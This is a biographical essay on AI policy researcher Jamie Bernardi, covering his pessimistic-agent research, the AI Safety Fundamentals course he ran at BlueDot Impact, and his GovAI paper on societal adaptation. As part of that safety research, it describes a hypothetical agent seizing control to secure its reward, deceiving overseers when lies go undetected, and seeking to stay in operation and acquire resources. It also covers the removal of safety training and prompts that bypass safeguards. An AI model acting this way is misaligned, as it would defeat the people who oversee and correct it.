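# Jamie Bernardi's career in AI safety education and AI governance research

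## From Cambridge physics to AI safety research, 2015 to 2021

Jamie Bernardi is a British AI policy researcher. He co-founded the education charity BlueDot Impact in 2022 and ran its AI Safety Fundamentals course. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, credits the course with shaping many professionals' introduction to the field. Before co-founding BlueDot Impact, he studied physics, worked as a machine learning engineer and briefly did technical research on cautious learning algorithms.

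AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or loss of control. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend. AI governance covers the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Much of the early interest in AI safety came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. In *May 2021* (2021), a report from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that EA had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety. Gleave saw this partly as a weakness, since it meant the field was missing most of the available AI researchers. Attempts to fix this kind of shortage are usually called field-building, which uses courses, funding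 and community to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem.

Most public information about Bernardi's early years comes from Bernardi himself. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) traces his interest in AI to his undergraduate years. He began Natural Sciences at St John's College, Cambridge, in 2015 and made friends there who liked to discuss emerging problems that few people were working on. AI capabilities were improving quickly, and he knew that practitioners worried about malicious use, misaligned values and loss of control. He graduated with an MSci in physics in 2019. Pour (2023), who interviewed him for a podcast, lists the same degrees and the engineering job that followed.

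That job was at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge start-up, where he spent two years building sound recognition algorithms. Its software classified noises such as breaking glass or a barking dog, for uses like home security. Meta bought the company in 2022, soon after he left.

Bernardi also ran a casual reading group in Cambridge on technical AI safety papers. By his own later account, many people wanted to join but came once, could not follow the discussion and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas and attendance stayed low. Others in the city also organised AI safety events. *Engineering Safe AI*, a university events listing on talks.cam, announced a series of talks and reading groups, with Adrià Garriga Alonso as the contact and a launch talk by the YouTube presenter Robert Miles.

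Bernardi's other documented involvement in Cambridge effective altruism is small. He wrote a guide to moving to the city while Cambridge EA CIC, a community interest company, was hiring. On his EA Forum profile, he says he meant the guide for a broad audience, including people outside EA. No public record shows that he sat on the committee of the university's EA student group. EA Cambridge's *What We Do* lists a committee without him, but the list appears to date from after his student years, so it is weak evidence about whether he served then. His recorded organising seems to have come after he graduated. He gives no exact date for the reading group, but it ran before the course he took on in 2021.

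### How a pessimistic agent works

During the pandemic, Bernardi began collaborating part-time with researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). They were trying to turn the theory in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, published at the 2020 Conference on Learning Theory, into working code.

Cohen and Hutter study reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. The agent normally learns that an action is bad by trying it. This is harmless in a simulator, but outside one some mistakes are permanent. Designers could forbid the bad outcomes if they could list them all, but Cohen and Hutter assume that this is impossible in a complex environment.

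Their agent chooses its actions as follows:

1. It holds a set of world-models. Each is a full hypothesis about the environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. Each carries a weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
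3. For each possible policy, it works out the expected future reward under every model it kept, and takes the lowest figure.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

In symbols:

$$\pi_t^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

Here h is the history up to the present step, the set under "min" contains the models the agent kept, and V is the value of policy π if model ν is true. Value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The parameter β sets the degree of pessimism. Raising it adds less likely models to the set, so the worst case can only get worse or stay the same.

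An example shows what β does. Suppose there is a single choice between a familiar action and a new one, with three world-models still under consideration.

| World-model | Weight | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: the new action works very well | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: the new action works well | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: the new action breaks something for good | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |

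An ordinary agent averages over the models, which gives 0.56 for the familiar action and 0.78 for the new one, so it takes the new one. With β at 0.8, a pessimistic agent also takes the new action. Models A and B have a combined weight of 0.9, which is enough for the agent to leave out C, so the worst cases are 0.5 for the familiar action and 0.8 for the new one. With β at 0.95, the agent has to include C as well, which lowers the worst case for the new action to 0, so it stays with the familiar one.

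An agent like this would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, each according to its weight. It then computes how well the mentor would do if both were right. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

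In the example with β at 0.95, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2. If it draws model A, the mentor's advantage is 0.4, so the agent defers with a 20% chance. The chance is 15% under model B and 0% under model C. Overall, the agent defers about one time in six. If the familiar action were also worth 0 under model C, the agent would defer every time.

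Bernardi's magazine article describes an algorithm that asks a human for help if it predicts that its action might cause harm. This is a fair summary, but the formal rule is slightly different. Predicted harm triggers a request only in the zero case. The agent makes its other requests because the mentor might earn more reward.

### What the theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter's first main result is that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is, so it is not just imitating the mentor.

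The second result is about safety. Take any event E that has never happened. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent is ever the one to make E happen for the first time goes to zero. More exactly, the probability that it never does so is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the weight the agent gave the true world-model at the start and c is a positive constant that depends on E.

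The proof uses a doctored copy of the true world-model that matches it exactly until E happens, after which reward is zero forever. Before E happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the original, so the ratio of their weights stays at a constant, c. If β is high enough, the copy very probably stays among the models the agent keeps. Any policy that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. This holds even if nobody has described E to the agent or thought of it.

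But the bound can require a lot of pessimism. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and c is 0.1, the formula gives a negative number at β = 0.95, which guarantees nothing, and a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act alone for a long period first, so that the true model has gained substantial weight by the time the agent takes over.

Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's guesses about the mentor, and that the rewards the agent observes stay above some positive minimum. The safety result also assumes that checking whether E has happened is computationally easy enough for a world-model in the set to do it. The theorem covers only the agent's actions, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor. Cohen and Hutter think it is better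 to rely on this than on a human overseer who steps in when something looks wrong, because an overseer may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that he or she would never have taken.

Another drawback is that the safety result applies equally to good and bad unprecedented events, so a very pessimistic agent will tend to leave both to its mentor. Also, no computer could run the full agent except with a very simple set of models.

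The forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an informal companion to the paper, uses an example to show why someone concerned with advanced AI might want such an agent. An agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its human operators are or on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. If it puts enough weight on the keyboard hypothesis, the best plan is to seize control and make sure the right keys are pressed. For a pessimistic agent that still considers the operator hypothesis, the worst-case value of that plan is limited, because seizing control would leave the operators unhappy. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, extends the argument to deception, claiming that the agent will not lie even if its most likely world-model predicts punishment only for lies that humans can recognise.

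### The 2021 experiments and the grant

The attempt to build a usable version was a project at AI Safety Camp, which forms online teams of newcomers around research projects. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, a summary of the 2021 projects, lists Bernardi in a team of five with David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke. Michael Cohen, the first author of the theory paper, mentored them.

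The team dropped explicit world-models. Their method, Distributional Q-Learning, uses Q-values, which estimate the long-run reward from taking a given action in a given state. A standard agent keeps one estimate for each action and picks the action with the highest. The team's agent keeps a distribution of estimates for each action and rates the action by a low quantile, somewhere below the median. Where the agent has little experience, the distribution is wide and its low quantile is far below the median, so the agent rates unfamiliar actions poorly. It rates a familiar action with a narrow distribution only slightly below its median estimate.

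They tested this in a gridworld, a small board of squares, with "cliffs" around the edge. Stepping off a cliff meant zero reward forever. As the theory predicts, the agent gradually stopped asking its mentor for help, ended up doing better than the mentor, and never fell off. But the test was easy. The mentor chose randomly among safe actions, so it was easy to outperform, and the board had a finite number of squares. Cohen and Hutter's theorems also do not cover the quantile method, so the experiment is the only evidence that it is safe.

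Evan Hubinger, another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, had doubts about the project from the start. When the fund gave Reber $3,273 for it in spring 2021, Hubinger wrote in the fund's report that the paper's guarantees would probably break in a fundamental way when applied to deep learning. His reason was that designers cannot really control what sort of agent deep learning produces by adjusting the training set-up, the data and the loss function. He called the grant speculative and supported it largely because of Cohen's track record.

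Reber then stopped working with Cohen, and Bernardi took over. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the fund's next payout report, lists a grant of $28,320 to "James Bernardi" for eight months' salary to do technical AI safety research with Cohen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford and FHI. Hubinger wrote this entry too. He referred readers to his earlier reasons, left the choice of collaborator to Cohen, and added that Bernardi had a solid machine learning engineering background and that the project had a reasonable chance of working out. The entry is the best independent evidence for this stage of Bernardi's career, and it fits his own account of winning a grant and leaving Audio Analytic to do the research full-time. He hoped to go on to a PhD.

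The project produced public code but apparently no paper. Bernardi shared the *Pessimistic Agents* repository, which has five contributors, under the username j-bernardi. It lists the simple table-based version as done and the deep-learning version, which the harder problems would have needed, as work in progress. The team built only the environment for a faithful version of Cohen and Hutter's original agent before putting that version on hold. Hubinger's objection was therefore never properly tested, at least publicly.

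Others developed these ideas further. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) extended the theory to agents that learn by imitation. He also developed a faster way to estimate uncertainty, which both kinds of agent must do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, addresses the same basic problem. It argues that algorithms that learn by trying every behaviour are unsuitable for high-stakes uses, and proposes agents that recognise when they are uncertain and ask a mentor.

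On his forum profile, Bernardi describes his own part as "a brief research stint". In 2021 he started running the AI safety course. He intended to continue the research alongside it, but demand for the course grew sharply and it soon took most of his time.

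## Running AI Safety Fundamentals and co-founding BlueDot Impact, 2021 to 2024

The course began as a fix for the Cambridge reading group, which kept losing its newcomers and had no obvious alternative to offer them. In his later essay on course design, *How educational courses help build fields*, Bernardi describes the advice beginners usually got in 2020. Some of it was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, which left beginners to tell the important posts from the half-finished ones on their own. The rest was to talk to researchers, which took up a lot of the researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of asking a basic question.

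In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, who worked at EA Cambridge, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a Cambridge PhD student who had earlier worked on safety at the AI company DeepMind. Ngo offered to put together a structured reading list, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

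Between January and March 2021, Erwan and Ngo tested the course on ten organisers of AI safety groups from around the world, partly so that the organisers could lead later discussions. Ngo taught half of them and Evan Hubinger taught the other half. Erwan then opened a second round to anyone online, expecting about 50 applications, and got around 260, though Bernardi gives the number as 230 in his essay. Lockdowns may have increased applications. The round ran over the summer with 168 participants and 28 facilitators (rounded down to about 150 and 25 in some accounts).

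Bernardi ran the course but did not create its original design, although the Ada Lovelace Institute writes that he "designed and ran" it. Ngo wrote the curriculum, and BlueDot Impact still named Ngo as its designer when it advertised the February 2023 round. Erwan set up the programme and ran it through the summer of 2021. Bernardi says that a future co-founder had built prototype courses and needed someone to take charge of the one on AI safety. He dates his start to 2021, and the first full round he is known to have run began in January 2022, when he ran it with Erwan. He may well have helped to design later versions, since his team rebuilt the alignment course in 2023.

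### What taking the course involved

Applicants to the free course sent a CV and described their experience of AI safety and their career plans. The organisers ranked the people they accepted by knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, then put people with similar backgrounds together in groups of about five. Each group met by video call for 90 minutes a week, after roughly two hours of reading, and a facilitator who knew the field led the discussion. Facilitators could take a one-hour training session that included role-playing a difficult meeting. From 2022, the organisers offered them about £800 each.

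The summer 2021 round had seven weeks of discussion, and by 2023 the standard was eight. Ngo's plan for early 2022 looked like this:

| Week | Topic | Main ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (optional) | Machine learning | What neural networks are and how training adjusts them |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | What the term means, and when there might be enough computing power to build it |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | How a system could end up with goals its designers did not intend |
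| 3 | Threat models | How such a system might cause a catastrophe, for instance by deceiving people |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Training on human demonstrations and judgements |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks | Splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check, and having AI systems debate each other |
| 6 | Other approaches | Looking inside neural networks, and mathematical theories of agents |
| 7 | AI governance | What the field covers and what useful work it had produced |

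Much of the case for worrying about AI was in week 2. Participants first read about outer alignment, the problem of writing a reward that captures what the designers want. They then read about inner alignment, the problem that even with the right reward, a system may learn some other goal that happened to score well during training. They finished with instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources. When Ngo published this plan, someone from the first round pointed out that the required readings now assumed that an AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and swapped in a reading that argued for that claim.

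After the readings, participants had four weeks for a project of their own. In 2021 this meant about ten hours of work, and many wanted more time, more expert help or a partner.

Ngo assembled the course almost entirely from existing papers, posts and videos. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to write its own teaching materials for AI safety and failed. Its organiser later thought that reusing materials was the crucial difference, because it lets a team concentrate on delivering the course.

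Governance started as a short alternative to the last three weeks of the 2021 course and grew into a course of its own. By July 2023 BlueDot Impact was offering a 12-week version that took about five hours a week, including a question session with an expert. It was aimed at people with policy experience, technical people who wanted to contribute to governance, and those early in their careers. At about the same time, the team renamed AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF).

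Participants' complaints were mostly about content. In *Thread*, Clifford asked people on the EA Forum what they thought of the alignment course. The handful who replied liked having a reason to do the reading and a place to get their mistakes corrected. But one wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. Another had hoped for a proper debate about whether AI threatens human survival, but found little of it and barely changed their mind. A third worried that some of the approaches were out of date.

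Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports a different complaint from some facilitators, who thought the course was not clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks. BlueDot agreed and blamed the session that introduces alignment. A fuller argument about catastrophic risk, with the objections included, would partly address both criticisms.

### Founding BlueDot Impact

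By January 2022, the course was drawing 450 applications, and the organisers made 342 offers. That August, Erwan, Bernardi and Will Saunter, who had also studied at St John's, founded BlueDot Impact as a spin-out from Cambridge Effective Altruism. BlueDot Impact said the founders wanted an organisation that could focus solely on courses. The team had also been running a course on alternative proteins.

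Most of BlueDot's known early money came through Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a first grant of $2,009,000 for general support in June 2022, two months before BlueDot was founded. This is presumably the seed grant that Bernardi mentions in his magazine article. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another £300,000 in June 2023, and Good Ventures lists £1,220,321 for that July. The three grants total about $3.9 million.

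The funder classified the 2022 grant as growing the EA community, but by 2023 it described the aim as a community focused on global catastrophic risks. Bernardi favoured a similar separation. Posting on the EA Forum as Jamie B, he argued that the main benefit of building a field around a single cause is the chance to create something new, apart from EA's norms and beliefs. People could then join because they cared about the problem, without accepting EA's whole philosophy. He was therefore hesitant about running such work through existing EA institutions and events.

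Bernardi's title was AI Safety Lead. He described his main duty as keeping the course content and the organisation's AI safety strategy up to date, with advice from researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and Cambridge's Machine Learning Group. Pour, who had taken the course before interviewing Bernardi, says Ngo and the Cambridge academic David Krueger were among those who helped create the courses.

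He says he had expected AI safety to stay a niche subject well into the 2020s. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed that, and in autumn 2023 he described BlueDot's latest project as educating the UK policymakers responsible for AI regulation. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* describes the project more modestly, as providing training materials on AI safety for UK policymakers. Neither account gives a department or a number of people, so the project's size is unclear.

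In a short forum post, which he admitted did not justify many of its claims, Bernardi wrote that people can work on AI governance without a technical background. He gave the example of watermarking, which tags a model's output so that others can tell that AI produced it. He thought a policymaker only needed to read a few papers, enough to understand what watermarking is and that no reliable method yet existed. To learn how AI companies work, he recommended making friends with a few machine learning engineers over taking an online course in the subject.

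At the start of 2023, the courses were on a static web page. The staff did not know whether participants were doing the readings, and mostly did not know whether they were attending. Moving one person to a different group took five to ten minutes of manual work. By the end of the year, the staff had redesigned the alignment course and built software to track readings and attendance. They could also launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, without adding staff. Around 100 local groups were using the curricula to run their own versions.

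### Bernardi's lessons, and the objections to the course

Bernardi does not claim that the essay will surprise experienced teachers. He wrote it for people trying to build up a young field, and he draws four lessons from AISF:

1. A space for everyone is a space for no one. Organisers should say who an event is for and what it assumes, and provide something else for other people.
2. Much of the value of a course comes from choosing the best existing material. This gives people a common set of ideas to discuss and criticise.
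3. It is worth looking for an "interest overhang", where more people want to learn about a field than existing teaching can absorb. Public talks, interviews and a sign-up form can test for this before anyone builds the course.
4. The impact of education is hard to measure, because it often comes long after the course and because participants were already interested in the subject.

The early history of the course supports the first and third lessons well. The second has a drawback that he doesn't really address. He writes that a curriculum frames a field's problems as its designer sees them, and that critics who disagree at least have something to engage with. That works for people who already know the field, but beginners are less able to notice what a reading list leaves out. The people who asked for more counter-arguments were describing roughly this problem, which matters more when 100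 other groups use the same list.

Bernardi says that eight weeks at five hours a week is too short to teach machine learning or international relations, so people who lack the necessary skills at the start will still lack them at the end. He also says a course is unlikely to create interest by itself. Most people who took AISF had already read a book or a few blog posts on the subject.

Some AI safety researchers did not want the course to exist, because they had taught themselves from the original papers and posts and thought that serious people could do the same. Bernardi grants that anyone willing to teach themselves this way was probably a promising researcher, and that the course's graduates had few places to go next. But he argues that self-study wastes the time of people who have other good options, that self-starters may never find the most important work, that a field eventually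 needs many people, and that a public curriculum helps outsiders spot gaps.

The point about time seems the strongest. Bernardi says he spent four years getting to the forefront of the field. The point about finding the right material is also sound, but publishing a curriculum only partly solves the problem. In a comment on *How educational courses help build fields*, a reader who had given career advice said most of the people they spoke to did not know the AISF curriculum was open to anyone for self-study. The argument from numbers is weaker for the early years, because Bernardi admits that next steps were lacking.

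Other critics feared that the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this was a reasonable worry before ChatGPT. He responds that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in safety, and that after ChatGPT the extra attention from one course hardly mattered.

Neither answer quite settles it. Applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they care about safety. Erwan's team asked about career intentions in the feedback form at the end partly because they knew applicants might exaggerate. What people say when they apply also doesn't determine which jobs they take later. BlueDot says its alumni include staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both do safety research while building some of the most capable models. The answer about ChatGPT is convincing for 2023 onwards, but it can't justify opening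 the course in 2021. Bernardi concedes that some critics remained unsatisfied, and says the team judged the risk worth taking.

### How good is the evidence that it worked?

The essay compares AISF with open online courses, where about 20% of people finish. It gives AISF's completion rate as closer to 80% in one place and about 75% in another. When a reader asked what counted as completion, Jamie B replied that he meant attending all eight discussions, and that he had given the figure from memory without checking it.

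The recorded figures are lower. In summer 2021, about 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Jones reports that 71% attended session 8 in the March 2024 round and 67% in the June round. The share who attended all eight can't be higher, so by Bernardi's own definition 75% looks too high, at least for those rounds. The comparison is also a bit unfair to open courses, which anyone can join with a click, whereas AISF selected its participants and put them in small groups that expected them to turn up. Still, the gap is large enough that the format probably helps.

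The completion rate is much lower if completion includes submitting a project. Only 17% of participants submitted one in the February 2023 round, when Bernardi was AI Safety Lead. BlueDot later described that round's project phase as unstructured and unhelpful. The share rose to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024, after the team added templates, weekly goals and examples of good projects.

What people did afterwards matters more, and the best evidence comes from the January 2022 round. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024 2026*, a fundraising document, says that 18 participants were working on AI safety when they started and 123 were about two years later, over a third of the 342 people offered a place. Staff based these figures on a survey and alumni's online profiles.

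Some of the extra 105 may have entered the field anyway. By BlueDot's count, 85 of them had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The round cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. If all 20 entered because of the course, that is around £7,500 per new person, before counting any benefit to the other 85. This would be cheap, but the estimate depends on BlueDot's reading of application forms and survey answers, with no comparison group, and the field was growing fast over the same two years. Following up the 108 applicants who got no offer would have helped a little, although they were presumably weaker candidates on average.

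Bernardi also points out that the counterfactual is missing, so he relies on what he saw at the time. He says thousands of technical people came into alignment through the course, and the team regularly heard that it had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. He doesn't say who told them about the interviews, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this.

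### BlueDot after Bernardi

Bernardi moved on to a GovAI fellowship in 2024, and most of BlueDot's growth has come since then. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for 2022 and 900 for 2023, which makes about 1,300 by the end of his last full year. Its review of 2023 lists more than 2,000 graduates, which is hard to reconcile with that total. BlueDot trained another 3,500 people in 2024, and by late 2026 the total had passed 10,000.

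Funding grew even faster. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) announced £3,867,018 over two years, then worth about $5 million. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) now lists the amount as $2,468,511, about half as much, after an unexplained change in February 2025. Good Ventures also lists a much larger later grant of $25,649,888 over three years. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total, so Open Philanthropy's first three grants, worth $3.9 million, are a small part of its funding.

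BlueDot now also runs in-person programmes and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. Erwan is still chief executive. BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, when it had a team of 20 and planned to reach 50 within a year.

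## The GovAI fellowship and the case for societal adaptation, 2024

In early 2024 Bernardi took what he called a temporary break from BlueDot Impact to join the Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then decided to leave BlueDot and move into policy work permanently. The best available source for the timing is second-hand. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact record*, in which a language model checked his job history against a web page, lists him as exploring new opportunities from April 2024 and rates the evidence for his exact leaving date as partial. Neither he nor BlueDot seems to have published a fuller explanation.

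In an article for his college magazine the previous autumn, written while he was still at BlueDot, Bernardi said he was excited that the UK would host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He expected a decade of back and forth between industry and governments over when to speed AI up and when to slow it down. He also worried that regulation could leave capital concentrated in the few companies and governments that developed the technology first. He didn't mention any plan to leave BlueDot.

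GovAI began in 2016 and separated from Oxford University in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). It advises governments and companies on AI and trains people for jobs in the field. Its fellowships bring newcomers and early-stage researchers to Oxford for three months to work on one research project. GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Bernardi's project became *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which he posted in May 2024 with Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung. They revised it in January 2025. According to his staff profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank he joined next as a fellow, Bernardi co-wrote the paper during his GovAI fellowship. The first three authors are listed in random order, so Bernardi's name coming first does not mean that he contributed the most. Mukobi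 had co-written a study of how language models might escalate conflicts when making military and diplomatic decisions. Greaves is an Oxford philosopher. Heim had also started at GovAI as a Winter Fellow before becoming a staff researcher, and Anderljung works there on AI regulation.

### Why limits on capabilities might not be enough

Most attempts to make AI safer act on the AI system itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask for, or keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) private. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions because they affect which capabilities developers build or how those capabilities spread. They support such measures but argue that society can't rely on them alone.

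Part of the reason is that chips get cheaper and better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less computing power. If training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and the cost halves every year, it would cost about $100,000 after ten years, which a small company could afford. A regulator that once had to watch a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands of developers in many countries. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post on his Substack that restates the paper for a wider audience, Bernardi writes that controlling all of them would be undesirable as well as infeasible.

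Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out to preserve the model's quality. Others publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and retrain them. The paper cites BadLlama, a project that cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Companies that keep their weights private have more control, but users still find prompts that get around the safeguards, and someone could steal the weights.

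The last premise is that the same capability often has good and bad uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps people who want to break into it and those who want to repair it, so limiting the capability affects both groups. It is hard to tell which group gains more. Bernardi thinks this is why debates over whether to release models freely have been more about ideology than evidence.

I think the premises support the paper's fairly modest conclusion that society should invest in other defences too. They would not support abandoning limits. The falling cost applies to a fixed level of capability, so the most advanced systems could still come from a few companies, and a limit that works for only three years still gives people that time to prepare. The premises also don't show that the other defences will work. Some of the supporting evidence comes from earlier research by the paper's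 authors. Heim co-wrote the study behind the claim about falling costs, and Anderljung co-wrote one of the papers on when restricting capabilities is worthwhile.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Bernardi compares this with climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also build flood defences to cope with the warming that happens anyway.

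The framework follows an AI system through five stages:

1. **Development:** someone builds a system with a certain capability.
2. **Diffusion:** more developers and users gain access to it.
3. **Use:** someone uses it in a way that could cause harm.
4. **Initial harm:** the use causes some first, direct harm.
5. **Impact:** the initial harm leads to wider damage.

Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion, while adaptation acts on the later stages. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely, *defence* prevents or reduces the initial harm from that use, and *remedy* limits the damage that follows.

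Bernardi's main example is a hypothetical AI system that can largely automate convincing spear phishing emails, which are deceptive messages written for a particular person. Avoidance could mean passing laws against such scams, enforcing them visibly, and getting better at detecting misuse, so that scammers expect to be caught. Defence could mean better spam filters, or warning people to read their emails more suspiciously. The initial harm is the theft of someone's login details, and remedy could then mean insurance or compensation for any money the victim loses.

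Some simple arithmetic shows how the three fit together. The expected loss is roughly

$$\text{emails sent} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{average loss}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that scammers send 10 million emails a month, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim £500. The total loss is £5 million. If enforcement reduces the number of emails by 20%, filters halve the success rate, and banks recover 30% of the stolen money, the loss falls to £1.4 million, although no single measure would cut it by more than half. If AI then tripled the number of emails, the loss would be £4.2 million, still less than at the start.

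Scammers would respond to better filters by writing better emails, so the savings might not last. Insurance, unlike the other measures, mostly moves the loss from the victim to everyone who pays premiums.

### Elections, infrastructure and AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues outline how the framework applies to three larger threats, but say that a proper treatment would need "vastly more detail and careful analysis".

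| Threat | Initial harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election manipulation | Voters form false beliefs about the election | Criminalise interference; make social media users prove they are human | Label or remove AI-generated content; record where genuine media came from | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| Cyberterrorism | Critical infrastructure goes offline or suffers lasting damage | Cooperate across borders to find and prosecute attackers; detect intruders early | Use AI to find and fix software flaws; share information about attacks | Keep backup power; practise restarting the grid; compensate victims |
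| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight | Restrict automation in some roles until systems prove trustworthy | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from power; share reports of failures |

In the election case, AI might impersonate a politician, give people the wrong polling date, or tailor false stories to individual voters. The result might then not reflect what voters want, or people could lose trust in elections generally. The authors also discuss the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people believe they can't tell real recordings from fake ones. Public awareness campaigns, one of the authors' own defences, could make this problem worse if they teach people to doubt everything. As a remedy, the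 authors point to rerunning elections, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done, though proving that AI changed enough votes to matter would probably be harder than proving ordinary irregularities.

The cyberterrorism case involves small groups gaining abilities that mostly belong to states. State-level attackers have already cut power in Ukrainian cities and damaged Iran's nuclear programme without AI. Terrorists may be more willing to attempt similar attacks because they fear retaliation less. When the paper came out, researchers disagreed about how well language models could exploit software flaws without human help, and the paper cited a sceptic. The threat looks less speculative now. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes increasingly notable uses of AI that year for both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

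People could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. A company or an army may give more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better on average. As the systems improve, their work may become too complicated for people to check, so the organisation starts to rely on AI auditors as well. The results could include occasional terrible decisions, military escalation or, if the systems' goals are incompatible with human ones, an existential catastrophe.

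The framework is also least consistent here, because one of the defences is to invest heavily in making AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them properly. That is alignment research, which works on the AI system itself, whereas Bernardi's Substack post describes adaptation as mostly happening outside the model. One could reply that alignment changes what a system does with its capabilities, not the capabilities themselves. Even so, part of the proposed backup for unsafe AI depends on making AI safer.

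### Resilience and the recommendations

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes a repeating cycle in which society assesses the risks, looks for suitable responses, implements them, and measures whether they work. It defines resilience as the capacity to keep doing this.

To assess a risk, people need information from several points in an AI system's life. Before training, developers can report how much computing power they plan to use. Before release, they or outside testers can check for dangerous capabilities. After release, companies can publish figures on how people use the system, and governments can collect reports of incidents. The authors expect information about incidents to be the hardest to gather, since AI's role in causing harm is often indirect. It is easier to link smoking to lung cancer than to work out how much an AI system contributed to a bad decision.

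Finding a response may involve inventing something, as engineers did with airbags. It also involves comparing costs and checking how much a measure would interfere with beneficial uses. Implementation then depends on whether people agree about the problem, whether institutions have the money and skills to act, and whether countries cooperate. One of the paper's examples is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which by spring 2024 had not received access to leading models before their release. Press reports attributed this partly to the difficulty of coordinating with institutes in several countries.

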